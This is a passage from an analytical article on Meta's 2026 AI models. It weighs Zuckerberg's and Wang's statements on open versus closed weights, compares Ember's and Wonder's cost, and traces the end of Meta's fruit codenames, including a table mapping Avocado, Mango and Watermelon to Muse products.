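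With Ember, Meta competes on price instead. Ember scored eight points less than Wonder at about a fiftieth of the cost per task. Its prices per token are a fortieth of Wonder's, so it must also have used fewer tokens, roughly a fifth fewer if the mix of input and output was similar. Meta does not appear to have published Ember's weights either, which suggests that a model's power is not Meta's only reason for keeping it closed.

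### Zuckerberg's September interview

Five weeks before Wang stated the policy, Zuckerberg argued for wide access to AI while speaking to Alex Heath, the host of Sources. This was a few days before Meta launched its Muse agent. He repeated the principles of his August essay, including that safety comes from checks and balances rather than restricting access.

He called it "quite dangerous" that some labs trained more advanced models without releasing them. He did not name them, though Heath's next question mentioned Anthropic and OpenAI.

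Zuckerberg spoke carefully about Meta's own models, saying that the company released some open models and did some closed work. He added, "It's not that everything we do is open source either." He did not say which models would stay closed or how Meta would decide, so Wang's October statement was more informative.

Constantin overstates the disagreement by describing Zuckerberg's position as "close to the opposite" of Wang's. Zuckerberg objected to models that nobody outside a laboratory could use, and Meta released Wonder as a product. Their positions are compatible if "access" means being able to use a model without having a copy of it.

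But Zuckerberg had also told Sources, according to The Next Web, that he worried more about a few laboratories controlling very capable AI. That worry applies to Wonder as much as it did to Muse Spark, because Meta is one of those laboratories, though more generous than some, and it still sets the terms for using the model.

His answer seems to be the Muse agent, which was to give each user roughly 100 million free tokens a week. He also promised a confidential system that would prevent even Meta from seeing what people store in it, and said Meta would publish the details within weeks. Even with that system, Meta would still control the model.

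Meta's order of release fits Zuckerberg's argument less well, because the people he most wants to empower get the best model last. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes his August essay, in which he says most other labs build AI "for companies, governments, or other institutions". He warned that this would favour large institutions over individuals. Yet Meta offered Wonder to developers first and planned to offer it next to people who pay for Muse. The specialised models for everyone else were to come "in the future". This order makes sense for a business, since serving a large model to billions of people is expensive.

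### The end of the fruit codenames

Zuckerberg and Wang discussed the codenames on the day they launched Wonder, in *Muse Wonder*, an episode of John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint (2026). Zuckerberg also recalled deciding at the end of 2025 to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before he had seen the new models, and asking Wang, "are you sure this is going to work?"

According to 新浪网, Zuckerberg joked that Meta had run out of fruit and needed a new naming scheme. Wang replied that the only fruit bigger than a watermelon was perhaps the durian, and nobody would want to name a model after that. 凤凰网 attributes the remark about running out of fruit to Wang, but in both accounts the joke was about finding a successor to Watermelon.

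In early November, Business Insider reported that Meta had decided internally to stop using fruit codenames. A person familiar with the matter attributed the decision to branding, saying the names did not suit the company's ambitions in AI. The podcast had already shown that Meta wanted a new naming scheme, so the report mainly added the reason, which rests on that one unnamed source. The change affects only the names Meta uses during development, not its product names.

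Meta itself had used the codename to build interest in Wonder by posting pictures of watermelons. 新浪网 notes that other companies have also used food names, such as OpenAI's "Garlic" and Google's "Nano Banana", but have recently preferred grander names like Mythos and Astra.

The three fruit codenames correspond to these products:

| Codename | Product | Release in 2026 | Weights by December 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
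| Avocado | Muse Spark | April 8 | Original version closed; version 1.2 opened in October as Muse Spark Open |
| Mango | Muse Image and Muse Video | Muse Image on July 7, when Meta also previewed Muse Video | Closed |
| Watermelon | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | October 12 | Closed |

凤凰网 links Mango to both the image and the video models, which supports the earlier inference about Muse Video. It also uses the name Watermelon for the whole Wonder series, whereas 新浪网 uses it only for Wonder Full. The two sites may just have condensed the same Business Insider story differently.
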